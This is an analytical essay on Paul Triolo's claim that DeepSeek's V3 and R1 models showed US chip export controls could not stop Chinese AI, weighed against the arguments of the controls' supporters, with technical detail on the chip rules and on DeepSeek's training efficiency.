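# Paul Triolo on DeepSeek and US chip export controls

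## The chip controls and the two DeepSeek models

Paul Triolo is a technology policy analyst in Washington who specialises in China. In early 2025 he argued that two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed that US restrictions on chip exports could not stop Chinese firms from building leading AI systems. Supporters of the restrictions took the same models as a reason to keep or tighten them. DeepSeek released the first model, V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. It released the second, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 is built on V3 and trained to reason through hard problems before answering. Both models have open weights, meaning anyone can download the learned parameters and run the models.

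Triolo is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, an advisory firm, and leads technology policy work in its China practice. He began as an engineer at a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley. According to his firm's profile, DGA Group's *Paul Triolo*, he spent more than 25 years in the US government analysing China's rise as a technology power, then founded the geo-technology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group. He now manages his firm's relationships with several AI companies, according to ISIG's biography, *Paul Triolo*. A disclosure in The Wire China's *Paul Triolo* lists semiconductor firms and companies in the AI supply chain among those his firm works with. Some of the firm's clients therefore have a financial stake in the rules he criticises, although that doesn't make his criticism wrong.

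### Why chips, and what the rules barred

Developers train and run large AI models on GPUs, the specialised chips that supply most of the processing power, or compute, behind AI. GPUs are easier to keep inside a border than algorithms, because they are physical goods, while algorithms spread through research papers. Nvidia, an American company, holds an estimated 90 percent of the AI chip market, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The US chip controls apply compute governance, the idea that governments can steer AI development by controlling who gets compute.

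The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that officials also linked the rule to a broader aim, citing remarks by Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, about keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

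Under the 2022 rule, a seller needed a licence to send China a chip that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The rule included the second limit because training a large model means splitting the work across thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave fast chips idle. The rule also restricted tools for Chinese factories making advanced chips, such as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence.

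Requiring a chip to exceed both limits turned out to be a mistake, because Nvidia could keep the processing power and slow only the links between chips. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and H800, which had data transfer rates below the rule's threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. US officials had expected any such chip to take years to develop. According to CSIS, they did not realise that Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses that it can blow after manufacture to switch parts off. Blowing fuses was enough to turn an A100, the leading chip of the day, into an A800, while the H800 took some minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but did not act until October 2023.

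The rule of 17 October 2023 dropped the link-speed test. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it would restrict any chip that exceeded either the old limit on processing power or a new limit on "performance density", roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. The bureau wanted to cover chips that the first rule had allowed but that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily). The new rule barred the H800. It also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a firm could not avoid the rule by taking delivery abroad.

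The third rule came on 13 January 2025, a week before R1, and dealt largely with the rest of the world. It extended licensing to many more countries, with exceptions for close allies and a quota for each of the others, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Applications to sell to China itself still faced a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, but did not restrict open-weight models. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), so neither DeepSeek model can count as evidence for or against the rule.

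### Which chips DeepSeek could buy

Three Nvidia chips come up repeatedly in the argument. The H100 is the full-strength version, and the H800 and H20 are weaker versions Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 and 2023 rules.

| Chip | Computing speed | Chip-to-chip bandwidth | Legal to sell to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Full | 900 GB/s | Never |
| H800 | Close to the H100, except in 64-bit arithmetic | 400 GB/s | March to October 2023 |
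| H20 | About a sixth of the H100 | No limit under the 2023 rule | After the October 2023 rule, and still legal when R1 appeared |

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives the bandwidth figures for the H100 and H800. The H800's cut in 64-bit arithmetic hardly hurts AI training, which uses much shorter numbers, so its main handicap was its slow links. The 2023 rule no longer tested link speed, and Nvidia had to cut the H20's processing power instead of its link speed. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from IFP, another think tank, puts the H200 at almost six times the power of the H20. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 with better memory.

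DeepSeek had only seven months to buy H800s, but that is plenty of time to place a large order. The chip launched in March 2023, according to TechRadar's *A look at the unbelievable Nvidia GPU*, and regulators brought the ban forward by weeks to 23 October, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. The ban didn't affect chips already in China. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, also had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any of these rules existed.

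It is less clear whether DeepSeek also had H100s. CSIS cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous industry sources, that DeepSeek and High-Flyer held at least 10,000 H100s, along with 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. DeepSeek would have had strong reasons to hide any H100s it had.

### How V3 saved compute

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and described the method in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The largest saving in computation comes from the model's structure. An ordinary "dense" language model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or a piece of one). V3 is a mixture of experts. Each of its 61 layers except the first three has 256 small networks, called experts, plus one shared expert that always runs. For each token, a routing step scores the 256 experts and activates the best eight. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671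 billion parameters, about 5.5 percent, on a given token.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much compute. That comparison somewhat overstates V3's efficiency, since a dense model of that size would probably also have been more capable.

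A common problem in mixture-of-experts models is that the routing step keeps choosing the same few experts, which overloads the chips holding them and leaves others idle. Developers usually add a penalty to the training objective to even out the load, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler method, giving each expert an adjustable offset that affects only the routing choice. After every training step, it lowered the offset for busy experts and raised it for idle ones.

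V3 also needs less memory for attention. When a model generates text, it refers back to everything earlier in the text, so it stores numbers for every past token. V3 has 128 attention heads that each work with 128 numbers, and a standard design would store two sets of these, or 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 instead stores a compressed summary of 512 numbers plus 64 that track position, for a total of 576, about one fifty-seventh of the standard amount. This helps mostly at inference, when people are using the finished model, rather than in training.

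DeepSeek also did most of V3's heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and saves memory. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so a single very large value can stretch the scale so far that the small values around it lose precision. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of values its own scale, and regularly moved the running totals into 32-bit arithmetic to keep rounding errors from building up. The most sensitive parts of the model stayed at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version.

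The last set of measures deals with the H800's slow links. V3's experts are spread across 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens must constantly move between chips. Without countermeasures, this would take about as long as the computing. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that sends one chunk of data while the chip computes on another. It also limited each token to at most four servers. It set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to move data, which left 15 percent of them unavailable for computation, and used the report to ask chip makers for separate hardware to do this job. The engineers also avoided tensor parallelism in training, which splits single calculations across several chips, because it runs badly over slow links.

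The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that all of DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". This is persuasive for the work on communication, and it is decent evidence that DeepSeek did train V3 on the chips it named. But it goes too far for the other decisions, because activating fewer parameters and using shorter numbers save compute on any chip, whatever the speed of its links.

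### What the $5.576 million covers

V3 became famous for its price. The figure comes from a short calculation in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (tuning the model to follow instructions) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
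| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek said the total excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the cluster. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer spent $1.63 billion on GPU servers, though that covers their whole fleet rather than V3 alone. CSIS mistakenly lists post-training among the omissions, but the third row shows that the total includes it. The $5.576 million is a fair measure of the compute in one successful run, but a poor guide to the cost of building a lab capable of one.

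### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek made R1 through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a reward for good results, and shifts towards whatever earned the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the recipe. The company began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which started from the base version of V3 and had no human-written reasoning to copy. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program then checked them, comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running code against a set of tests, and scored each answer against the rest of its group:

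advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An older, widely used method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. Using the group average instead saves a good deal of memory and compute.

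During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and revisit mistakes. Its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. In the revised paper, DeepSeek reported that all this work took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 an hour, on top of the cost of V3.

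The obvious comparison for R1 in January 2025 was o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. On two sets of maths problems, R1 scored 79.8 percent against o1's 79.2 (AIME 2024) and 97.3 against 96.4 (MATH-500). On GPQA Diamond, which tests science at PhD level, o1 led by 75.7 to 71.5. DeepSeek reported these figures, taking o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. By these figures, a Chinese model was roughly level with a leading American one in maths at the time, and somewhat behind in science.

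By 27 January 2025, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value that day, though its share price later recovered most of the loss.

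## Why Triolo said DeepSeek showed the limits of the controls

On 21 January 2025, six days before Nvidia's shares fell, MIT Technology Review published "There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race", an essay by Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology entrepreneur. They argued that access to large amounts of compute no longer gave the United States a lasting advantage. They wrote that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "essentially disappeared" and that Chinese labs were getting "near equivalent results" with much less compute. They also thought the controls were backfiring by pushing China to become self-sufficient sooner.

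The essay doesn't name DeepSeek. It appeared one day after R1, so it is very unlikely to have been based on that model, but V3 had been out for some weeks and fits the essay's description. "Essentially disappeared" was too strong, because by DeepSeek's own figures R1 still trailed OpenAI's o1 in science, and OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier.

Graylin and Triolo cited Gina Raimondo, the outgoing Commerce Secretary, whose department ran the controls. They wrote that she had finally admitted that using controls to hold China back was a "fool's errand". She used the phrase in an interview with The Wall Street Journal in December 2024, while arguing that American investment in innovation mattered more than export controls. She was not giving up on the controls, which her department tightened that same month and added to with another rule on 13 January. Her remark supports the view that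 controls alone won't keep the United States ahead, which is a weaker claim than the one Triolo used it to support.

In Barron's on 27 January, the day of the Nvidia sell-off, Triolo said DeepSeek marked an "inflection point" that he had predicted two years earlier. His published comments from autumn 2022 were less definite. Shortly before the first rule came out, he wrote in an op-ed quoted by DGA Group (2022) that new restrictions "could profoundly impact" chip, cloud and AI companies around the world. A week after the rule, he wrote that it was "not yet clear how Beijing will respond", according to Albright Stonebridge Group's *Paul Triolo for The China Project on U.S.-China tensions*. By August 2024 he had written a long essay on how China's chip industry was mobilising against the controls, which he discussed with Kuo (2024) in *China's Response to U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls*.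 The essay is closer to a prediction, but it came only months before V3, so the claim that he predicted this two years earlier rests on his word.

Triolo then questioned whether Washington could design finely targeted controls at all, let alone ones whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks, in his new newsletter, AI Stack Decrypted, according to the news digest *Analysts debate export-control strategy* (2025). He also called for more cooperation with China on AI safety, because malicious actors could now get advanced AI more easily. On 5 February he recorded a conversation with the writer Robert Wright, *The Truth About DeepSeek* (2025), about whether the "chip war" had backfired. The same day, The Wire China published RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which concluded instead that America needed smarter controls.

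Triolo made his fullest statement of 2025 in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in the middle of the year. He wrote that V3 and R1 had shown that Chinese firms could develop advanced models "despite U.S. export controls". This finding is true but limited, because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the first rule had failed to cover.

Triolo argued that DeepSeek, together with efforts by the Chinese technology company Huawei to rebuild the country's chip supply chain, showed how difficult it was to slow Chinese firms, let alone stop them. He said Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, "now basically admits" that the controls had failed and had sped up Chinese AI. Triolo did not quote Schmidt, so this is his reading of Schmidt's position.

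### The argument, step by step

Triolo never set out his argument as a list, but his texts from 2025 and 2026 fit together like this:

1. A shortage of chips pushes engineers to get more out of the chips they have.
2. This efficiency lets Chinese labs build models close to the frontier.
3. Open weights spread those models beyond the reach of chip rules.
4. Chinese chips gradually make up the remaining shortage.
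5. The controls therefore cost a great deal and cannot stop Chinese AI.

Triolo's best evidence that scarcity drives innovation comes from Huawei, which wrote its own operating system, HarmonyOS, after US rules cut its phones off from Google's services. Senior Huawei officials asked Triolo why they would have gone to that trouble if they could have used Android. He told the story in a summer 2026 podcast interview, Differentiated Understanding's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*.

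Triolo mostly asserts that the controls drove DeepSeek's innovations. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an early 2026 essay for the Asia Society, he gave mixture-of-experts designs and low-precision arithmetic as examples of innovation "driven by necessity". But a lab with plenty of GPUs also has good reason to use both. DeepSeek's work to get around the H800's slow links is better evidence for his point.

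V3 and R1 are good evidence that an efficient lab can get close to the frontier. But in 2025, two models from one company were not enough to show that Chinese labs could stay there while their rivals had more compute. By 2026 Triolo had more examples, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese lab Zhipu, which he said matched Anthropic's Fable on some benchmarks.

Triolo's point about open weights is the strongest part of his argument. Chip rules can't stop anyone from downloading a file, and he said in the 2026 interview that American companies, including Microsoft and Coinbase, were using Chinese open models or considering it. In The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, also from 2026, he argued that interventions like the US government's temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 make Chinese open models more attractive to customers who worry about losing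 access to American ones.

But running a model for millions of people still takes a lot of chips. Triolo himself described the H20 as a chip for inference, and said US officials banned it in April 2025 because they saw inference as the last choke point in hardware. Open weights let a foreign company run DeepSeek's models on its own GPUs, but DeepSeek still needs GPUs to serve its users in China.

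Triolo's 2025 argument was weakest on Chinese chips. He conceded in The Cairo Review that the controls "will complicate" Chinese firms' access to large quantities of advanced compute. He said the pressure would ease as domestic supply grew, but gave no production figures or date. He also wrote, also without figures, that both countries already had enough compute for at least the next two generations of models.

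Triolo's account in the 2026 interview was much more detailed, and it shows how difficult the controls had made chip production in China. SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, had ordered one of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, but the Dutch government withdrew the export licence under American pressure. SMIC therefore made 7-nanometre chips on older machines, which was close to the limit of what those machines could do. Triolo said more than 90 percent of its phone chips were usable, but far fewer of its AI chips were, because they are denser and more complicated. AI chips were in short supply, and he had heard in China that SMIC cut one start-up's allocation after a larger company offered more money.

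He also saw progress, and expected SMIC to bring more advanced capacity online within six months, perhaps doubling it. Developers had told him at a Shanghai conference in 2025 that Huawei's AI hardware was hard to work with, but he thought it was catching up with Nvidia's as DeepSeek and others helped improve the software. By 2026 he had evidence that domestic chips were easing the shortage, though his own examples show they had not ended it.

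Triolo concludes both that the controls cannot stop Chinese AI and that they aren't worth having, but these claims need different evidence. Good Chinese models are enough to support the first. For the second, he would need to weigh how much the controls slow China against their costs. He complains, fairly, that the government did no cost-benefit analysis before October 2022. He has written a good deal about the costs, but he hasn't done such an analysis either.

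### The costs he counts

Triolo puts the damage to chip and equipment makers, including Nvidia, Samsung and the Dutch toolmaker ASML, at hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no breakdown. He argues that lower sales leave them less to spend on research, so the harm builds up over a decade. He cites an April 2024 study by the New York Fed, part of the US central bank, which found that export controls "impose significant costs on domestic firms". He also cites a November 2024 CSIS study, which concluded that the controls were hurting American companies' market share and speeding up China's relative progress. Both studies came out before V3 and R1, so this part of his case does not depend on DeepSeek.

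In the 2026 interview, Triolo described one way the controls cause the damage. They forced American toolmakers to pull their staff out of Chinese chip factories. Japanese and Chinese competitors then got access to the American machines, he said, and learned things they could not have learned while the Americans were in charge of the equipment. Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones abroad.

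In 2026, Triolo talks about Chinese retaliation more than any other drawback of the chip controls. On 4 April 2025, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and magnets containing them, which are used in cars, missile guidance systems and the machines that make chips. Triolo calls rare earths "a real choke point" that will take the West about ten years to undo, and he blames the chip controls for provoking Beijing into using it. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Beijing announced the licensing two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. Gallium supports his argument better, because China banned its sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened the chip controls. Triolo said he works on rare earth licensing for companies every day, so he knows the problem first-hand but also has clients who would benefit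 from a truce.

Triolo's argument about Taiwan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Many in Washington believe that the first country to build it will gain a decisive strategic advantage. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the most advanced GPUs. Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review that Beijing might move against Taiwan, when it otherwise wouldn't, if it thought American companies were close to AGI and were using Taiwanese chips to build it. He also feared that either side might launch cyber or physical attacks on the other's data centres.

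This is hard to reconcile with the claim that large-scale compute is no longer a lasting advantage. If that claim were true, Beijing would have little to gain from cutting off the chip supply. Triolo has a reasonable answer, which is that governments act on what they believe, and a mistaken belief that the other side was about to win could still start a war. But in that case the risk comes from the whole idea of an AI race, and dropping the chip controls would remove only part of the risk.

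Triolo also wrote in 2025 that US policy "has blocked" progress towards an international AI safety regime and would continue to do so, since no such regime can work without China. US blacklists had already made it harder for some Chinese organisations to take part in international conferences. But he also described a meeting in Singapore that spring where Chinese researchers and academics discussed safety research with people from OpenAI and Anthropic, although no leading Chinese AI company attended. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI while chip controls were still in force. Triolo attributed this to alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. So the controls may make cooperation harder, but they have not prevented it.

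### What he would do instead

In 2025 Triolo's proposals were mostly about diplomacy. He wanted a US-Chinese channel for discussing AGI, with looser controls on inference chips as one possible way to build trust. He wanted China to participate fully in a revived Bletchley process, the series of international AI safety meetings that Britain began in 2023. He also wanted Chinese companies to join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body.

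He proposed that the whole industry eventually publish its model weights so that outsiders could see how close anyone was to AGI. This is hard to reconcile with his worries about misuse. In the same essay he noted that some Chinese models lacked safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. By summer 2026 he was describing uncontrolled access to advanced models as a threat that Washington and Beijing had to tackle together.

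Triolo set out his plan for the controls themselves in the Asia Society essay. The "small yard, high fence" of its title was Jake Sullivan's phrase for guarding a few critical technologies tightly. Triolo argued that the controls had grown to cover whole supply chains, partly because the government kept the same definition of "advanced" while the industry progressed. He proposed raising the limit as technology improved. For chip-making tools, he would move it from 16 or 14 nanometres to 3 or 2. He would also drop the controls on memory chips and set up a standing panel of industry experts to keep the limits up to date.

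For GPUs, he suggested drawing the line at Rubin or Feynman, two coming generations of Nvidia chips. He presented the sliding scale as a middle way between banning everything and keeping the current limits. But Rubin was not due until later in 2026, so a line there would have let China buy every Nvidia GPU then on the market, including Blackwell, the most advanced generation.

In January 2025, Triolo had doubted that Washington could manage finely targeted controls at all. His plan now called for such controls, on a sliding scale with regular reviews, and he accepted that export controls could be a temporary tool within a wider strategy.

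### How his view had changed by 2026

In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Triolo told Kuo (2025), in *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*, that the H200 was "certainly better than what most companies in China have access to". He denied that it would give China a strategic advantage, since Blackwell chips were still off limits. But if an older-generation chip was better than what most Chinese companies had, the controls had kept useful chips from them.

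He still resisted that conclusion in early 2026. In the Asia Society essay, he wrote that supporters kept saying the controls had slowed China, even as Chinese labs released one advanced model after another. "What has been slowed and what has been the gain?" he asked.

By summer, Triolo accepted that the controls had partly worked. Asked about them in the Differentiated Understanding interview, he said "of course it worked" when it came to making GPUs to match Nvidia's. He agreed that the United States had also slowed China to some degree on AI models, but he thought the slowdown had not "been that significant". He put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at perhaps two or three months and wondered whether a gap that small mattered. In January 2025 he had written that there was essentially no gap.

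He had also softened his view of compute. "The scaling does still hold," he said, meaning that more GPUs and more training still produce better models. He added that other things matter too, such as the software tools around a model, and that many useful applications don't need the best model. This position is more careful and more convincing than the one in MIT Technology Review. But he also gave up part of his original argument, because if more compute still produces better models, restricting it still has an effect.

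Triolo still called choke points a bad idea and still thought the policy's costs were greater than its benefits.

The small gap he described also arose while Chinese labs had a way around the controls, so it doesn't show that they could keep up without it. He said in the same interview that Chinese companies could still train models on restricted Nvidia chips by renting them remotely in Japan and elsewhere. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule covering some of this remote access, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

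## Why supporters of the controls drew the opposite lesson

Supporters of the chip controls agreed with Triolo that V3 and R1 were impressive. Gregory Allen, who wrote the March 2025 CSIS report, said it was "simply false" that DeepSeek had faked its results as propaganda, as some commentators claimed. He pointed out that American university researchers had already reproduced some of the results. But he and other supporters denied that good Chinese models meant the controls had failed, and most of them wanted Washington to tighten the rules.

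### V3 tested the old rule

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. In the RAND commentary of February 2025, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim therefore argued that V3 had exposed a gap in the first rule rather than showing that controls can't work. They wrote that if the Commerce Department had closed the gap sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's.

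Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 H800s. The same number of H20s would have taken just over a year, according to a rough calculation that ignores the time saved by their faster links. To finish in 57 days, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s. It could probably have obtained them, because CSIS says Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, and SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's own stock at more than twice the number needed. So a better rule in 2022 would have made V3 slower or more expensive to train, but probably wouldn't have prevented it.

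Supporters also said the corrected rule needed time to work. In *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Heim and Sihao Huang wrote that Chinese companies were still using data centres built before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. They expected the real test to come when Chinese firms had to upgrade or expand.

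*DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, makes the same case and adds a timetable. It argues that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and ship, so the gap would grow as American companies installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips and China's stockpiled ones wore out. It concludes that "export controls require patience". US officials also expected Blackwell to show the effect of the controls, according to *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, but Rhodium itself thought "the jury is still out".

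Triolo answered the call for patience in a footnote in The Cairo Review. He wrote that some supporters, whom he didn't name, now admitted that the controls could take a decade to give American developers a clear advantage. He called the claim "dubious at best", arguing that by then AGI would probably be close or already here and China's chip industry would have made huge strides. This is a good objection to anyone who asks for a decade, but the Foundation for American Innovation wanted the controls in place for 2025–2027, when it expected AI's power to grow sharply.

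But supporters who call for patience without setting a deadline can excuse any result. And if it was too early in 2025 to say that the controls had failed, supporters couldn't yet say that they had worked either.

### V3 was close to an existing trend

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published the best-known defence of the controls on 29 January 2025. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and benefits if DeepSeek is short of chips. Amodei's argument may still be right, but part of it relies on company figures that outsiders can't check.

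Amodei's argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* started from the observation that models get steadily better as developers spend more on training. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Better methods lower the cost of each level, so if an improvement doubles efficiency, the 40 percent model costs $5 million instead of $10 million.

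Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged that V3 was worse than the leading American models of a year earlier, by an amount equal to a factor of two in training cost. Together these give:

4 (a year of normal progress) × 2 (the weaker model) = 8

So on the normal trend, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train as those American models. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's comparable model, had cost "a few $10M's". Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with his figure. He concluded that V3 was on the trend at best.

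The fourfold figure matters a lot here, and other estimates give it some support. RAND reports that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Hardware performance for the same money doubles every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year, and multiplying the two gives about four. But the Foundation for American Innovation gives a wide range for algorithms alone, equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months. At the slow end of that range, V3 would have been ahead of the trend.

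Amodei accepted that V3 marked a change even if it was on trend, because a Chinese company had never before been the first to show the expected savings. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he called DeepSeek's arrival among the companies able to train leading models "a milestone".

Amodei thought R1 was less interesting than V3. Developers had only just begun using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, so spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains. Several companies with strong base models could therefore reach a similar level cheaply. He predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as companies spent hundreds of millions or billions on this kind of training.

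He also argues that companies spend the savings on training better models, so demand for chips keeps growing. Early evidence supported him. According to CSIS, after R1's release Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced 2025 spending on AI chips and data centres that was nearly 50 percent above the previous year's record. The price of renting H100s from Amazon also rose as customers began using DeepSeek's models. Investors who sold Nvidia shares because they thought efficient models would reduce demand for chips were mistaken.

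The trend also weakens Triolo's claim that scarcity drove DeepSeek's innovations. American labs were working on efficiency too, and Lin and Heim argued that if less compute produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field. Allen added that DeepSeek's parent was "obsessively focused" on efficient computing before the controls existed, because its trading depended on speed. Heim and Huang suggested that DeepSeek may have needed plenty of chips to try the many methods that taught it how to use fewer. But Allen accepted that the controls had influenced which innovations DeepSeek pursued, especially those suited to the H800's limits.

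### What Liang said about chips

Supporters of the controls liked best to cite DeepSeek's own founder, Liang Wenfeng. In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates in full, he said that his company had no plans to raise money and that money had never been the problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (as quoted by CSIS).

This is good evidence that DeepSeek wanted more chips and couldn't easily buy them. It is hard to reconcile with Triolo and Graylin's claim that large amounts of compute no longer gave the United States a lasting advantage. But Liang was speaking five months before V3. DeepSeek then released two models close to the American frontier, so the shortage hindered the company but didn't stop it, as Triolo would expect.

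Supporters made too much of another remark from Liang, that DeepSeek needed about four times as much computing power as its best competitors to get the same results. Heim and Huang called this a "4x compute disadvantage", and Allen attributed it to the H800. But in the passage Heim and Huang quote, Liang multiplies two separate twofold gaps, and export controls don't cause one of them, which is that DeepSeek learned less from the same amount of data. He was also describing how much compute DeepSeek needed, not how much it had.

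Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies, citing reports that it had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. He guessed that major American companies had two to three times as many. This helps explain how DeepSeek built such good models under the controls, but it also means that the controls had not held DeepSeek back much by early 2025. Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek's mix of chips showed the controls were "actually working", since otherwise it would probably have had only H100s. His two claims are compatible if the controls had mainly affected which chips DeepSeek got.

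Allen saw further evidence of a shortage after R1 became popular, when DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it far more likely that it had run out of computing capacity. He may be right, but the outages are weak evidence about the effect of the controls, because OpenAI, which had no trouble with export rules, also had to limit access to its GPT-4.5 model when it ran short of GPUs.

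### What more compute buys

The most important argument for the controls is that compute also determines how many experiments a lab can run, how much training data it can generate and how many people can use its models. Sam Winter-Levy made this argument, which doesn't depend on DeepSeek's past, in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Lin and Heim compared training a model to a chemistry experiment in which a lab tries many mixtures and discards most of them, and a lab with more chips can make more attempts.

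Heim and Huang distinguished two effects of better efficiency. The "access effect" lets smaller labs reach abilities that used to be too expensive for them. The "performance effect" lets labs with more chips use the same methods to build better models.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two fit together. Lab A has 10 units of compute and Lab B has 1. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The percentages are the share of coding tasks each lab's model can solve, based on Amodei's made-up figures and counting one unit as $1 million of training.

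| Stage | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 × 1 = 10 (40%) | 1 × 1 = 1 (20%) |
| B becomes ten times as efficient | 10 × 1 = 10 (40%) | 1 × 10 = 10 (40%) |
| B publishes its method and A adopts it | 10 × 10 = 100 (60%) | 1 × 10 = 10 (40%) |

B catches up only until A copies the method, and then A again has ten times as much effective compute as B. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, and Allen reported that American companies were already using them. The Foundation for American Innovation compared this to Henry Ford finding a way for his cars to go ten times as far on the same fuel, which would make large oil reserves more valuable.

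The example assumes that A can use the whole method, but some of DeepSeek's work dealt with the H800's slow links and would help a lab with H100s much less. The example also assumes that A had not already found the method in private. If A had, B would never have caught up. According to CSIS, American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques without publishing them.

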